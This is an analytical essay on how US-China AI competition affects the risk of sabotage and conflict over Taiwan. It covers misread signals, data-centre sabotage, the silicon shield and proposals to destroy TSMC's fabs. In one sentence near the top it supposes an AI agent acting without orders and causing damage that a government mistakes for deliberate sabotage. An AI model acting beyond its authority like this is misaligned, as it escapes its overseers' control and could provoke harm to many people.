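The United States and China would find it harder to read each other's signals in a Taiwan crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep clarifying their lines through detailed, continuing dialogue. They say that if everything else fails, early escalation can itself show a rival that it has gone too far. But players in the CSIS blockade games often misread such signals, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on this.

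With contact suspended, a government could also mistake damage done by an AI agent acting without orders for deliberate sabotage, and reply in kind.

### During a blockade or a war

If the United States and China were fighting, the attacked government would have to decide whether damage to an AI data centre was meant to slow research or to help win the war. In peacetime it has several clues. Most of them disappear once shooting starts:

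| Clue | In peacetime | In a war |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A data centre that trains AI | The same data centre may also plan air strikes or break codes |
| Scale | One site | One site among many under attack |
| Timing | Soon after the project crossed a known line | Could just as well follow the fighting |
| Explanation | The attacker can say what would make it stop | Contact is probably suspended, and each side expects the other to lie |

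How a government interprets an act of sabotage can depend more on the circumstances than on the attack itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that in an ordinary month there is a 1 per cent chance that China cuts the power to an American AI data centre purely to slow a project, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it starts a war. Suppose also that it would open half of such wars with the same power cut. If China does cut the power, the chance that a war has begun is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5 per cent. During a blockade, the monthly chance of China widening the conflict might be 10 per cent. If the other figures stay the same, the chance that the power cut is the start of a wider war rises to 5 / 6, or about 83 per cent. A government that thinks a wider war is that likely will not respond as if it faced a limited warning.

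Deterrence would also fail, because a threat works only if the other side can avoid the harm by complying. China would have little reason to stop an AI project to save its data centres if it expected American missiles to hit them anyway.

Sabotaging a rival's research has a precedent in the Second World War. Germany got the heavy water it needed for its nuclear research from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment in February 1943, American bombers attacked the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock. The Allies used covert and open methods in turn, but they wanted to destroy the research and never offered to stop if Germany gave it up.

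A chip shortage would make such attacks more tempting. At the sales rate expected for 2026, the world could replace 1 million lost H100-equivalents in about 12 days. If a war had cut world output to 3.75 million a year, replacing them would take more than three months. Huawei alone would need over a year at its 2026 rate. Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage may not work because companies can rebuild data centres, but that objection is much weaker when chips are scarce.

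If the United States stayed out of a war over Taiwan, Washington and Beijing could still limit their sabotage, though they would have little contact and be deeply suspicious of each other. A short blockade would be more confusing because it could itself count as sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja list the AI chip supply chain among the things a powerful state could block for months or years. Beijing might close Taiwan's ports over a political dispute, and Washington might conclude that the real target was American AI.

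### How AI rivalry could lead to a move on Taiwan

That conclusion might sometimes be correct. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, explain how the AI race could give Beijing an extra reason to act. Aidan Powers-Riggs works at CSIS and Sam Bresnick at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their argument has four steps:

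- American officials and AI executives keep describing advanced AI as a decisive source of power and promise to reach it first.
- The American lead rests largely on chips from Taiwan, which export controls increasingly deny to China.
- Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States is close to a breakthrough and that their own pace isn't enough.
- They would then look for a way to slow American AI, and taking Taiwan would cut off the chips while also achieving unification.

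Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it does, cutting off the island would do less damage to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to cause such damage would prefer to move sooner. The political calendar could add to the pressure, since the Communist Party's congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader, and both Taiwan and the United States hold presidential elections in 2028.

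*AI 2027* has Chinese hawks reasoning in nearly the same way, but it is fiction. In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that AI that matches humans across most tasks is unlikely to cause a preventive war, meaning one started to stop a rival from becoming stronger. They think such a war is more likely if one country already has this AI and wants to keep others from getting it than if a country is trying to prevent a rival's monopoly.

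This ordering makes sense because a government that attacks before anyone has the technology would be risking war on a forecast, while one that already has it knows its value and may expect to win. If Burdette and Demelash are right, an American attack on Chinese data centres after an American breakthrough deserves at least as much attention as a Chinese move on Taiwan before one.

### How strong the motive is

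A common objection is that invading Taiwan would not give China working fabs. This is relevant if Beijing wants TSMC for itself, but matters little if it wants to deprive the United States of chips, since ruined fabs would do that too.

China also buys chips from Taiwan, and its economy is more exposed to a chip shock than America's, which is a strong reason for restraint. But its AI industry depends less on Taiwan than America's does, so a leader who cared most about the AI race would be less deterred by the loss than one who cared about jobs and exports.

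Chinese leaders may not expect superintelligence soon. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is hard to tell what Xi believes, and that China seems to be concentrating on applying AI in fields such as robotics. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which no moment of strategic defeat is approaching. This is probably the best reason to think the risk is low for now, but it could change quickly after one dramatic American success.

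Sovereignty remains Beijing's main concern, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress. They also cite China's weak economy and doubts about its army's readiness as reasons for Xi to wait. The AI race is therefore more likely to affect when China acts than whether it wants Taiwan. If the risk of a serious crisis were 5 per cent a year without the AI race and 6 per cent with it, the chance of at least one crisis in five years would rise from 23 to 27 per cent. That increase would be worth avoiding, but most of the risk would exist without the AI race.

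Stopping Taiwan's chip exports would also be a slow way to delay a rival that seemed close to a breakthrough. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and on the earlier figures they would still have more than five times China's compute after three years. A government that feared superintelligence within months would get faster results by hacking data centres or stealing the leading model. A blockade would do more to counter a lead that grew over several years, but Beijing would then have less reason to act quickly.

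Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model today if it wanted to. As long as that is true, Beijing has an easier way to keep up than fighting over Taiwan. Better security at American companies would help keep AI from terrorists and have other benefits, but it would also remove that option and make Taiwan a relatively more attractive target.

Plans that rely on a US lead probably raise the risk of war more than plans that rely on an agreement. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner argue publicly that the United States can secure a lasting or even decisive advantage. Those arguments help persuade Washington to invest, but Chinese officials can read them too, and anyone in Beijing who believes that time is running out can treat them as evidence. An agreement that let China see what American projects are doing would weaken that belief.

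### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. The idea, according to Defense Priorities, is that American and Chinese dependence on Taiwan's chips both deters an invasion and assures Taiwan of American protection. The think tank, which favours a smaller American military role abroad, argues that belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending and left the island poorly prepared.

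The shield can only deter actions that would cut off the chip supply. China could quarantine Taiwan's ports but let cargo planes carry chips to foreign customers for as long as the fabs had power. Companies that would protest loudly if they lost their chips might then put little pressure on their governments to help Taiwan.

Export controls also weaken the shield, because they leave China's AI industry with less to lose. The remaining protection comes from the wider Chinese economy's need for chips and the world's fear of a depression.

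### Destroying the fabs

In *Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. They suggested a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically, and plans to evacuate skilled engineers. They wanted to make Taiwan costly to conquer without promising that American forces would fight a great-power war over it.

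The proposal works only if Beijing values the fabs, since a government invading to cut off American AI would welcome their destruction. The threat also adds little to what China should already expect, because TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that a military takeover would leave the fabs unable to operate. And Taiwan's government does not want its most valuable industry destroyed. When an American congressman discussed the idea in 2023, Taiwan's defence minister said that the island's armed forces would not tolerate it.

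An automatic trigger that destroyed Taiwan's fabs at the first landing would be especially harmful to AI plans, because it would go off before anyone knew who would win. In most of the CSIS invasion games, China's landing failed, and some fabs might survive such a war and restart within months or a few years. Disabling the chipmaking machines would be less drastic, since it would deny the fabs to an occupier but leave some chance of restarting them later. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC can disable the machines remotely.

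### What American fabs change

Governments disagree about whether building fabs in the United States makes Taiwan safer. Some argue that it does, because Beijing would gain less from cutting off the island if American AI companies could get their chips elsewhere. Others fear that Washington would care less about defending Taiwan once it could do without Taiwanese chips.

Some American politicians have given Taiwan reason to worry. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then running for president, said that the American commitment to Taiwan should change once the United States had achieved semiconductor independence. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued, in contrast, that the United States could protect Taiwan better if it made half of its own chips, because it could hardly rely on the island's supplies during a war there. Both arguments are plausible, and the second is stronger if American forces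 need those chips to fight.

If Beijing mainly wants to slow American AI, the new American fabs give it a reason to act before they open. If it mainly wants the island, it has a reason to wait until the United States has less at stake in defending it. Sovereignty matters more to Beijing than chips, so waiting should usually look better, at least until Chinese leaders become convinced they are about to lose the AI race for good. A planner who supports American fabs as a safeguard for AI could reduce both dangers by also supporting a clear commitment to Taiwan that doesn't depend on its chips.
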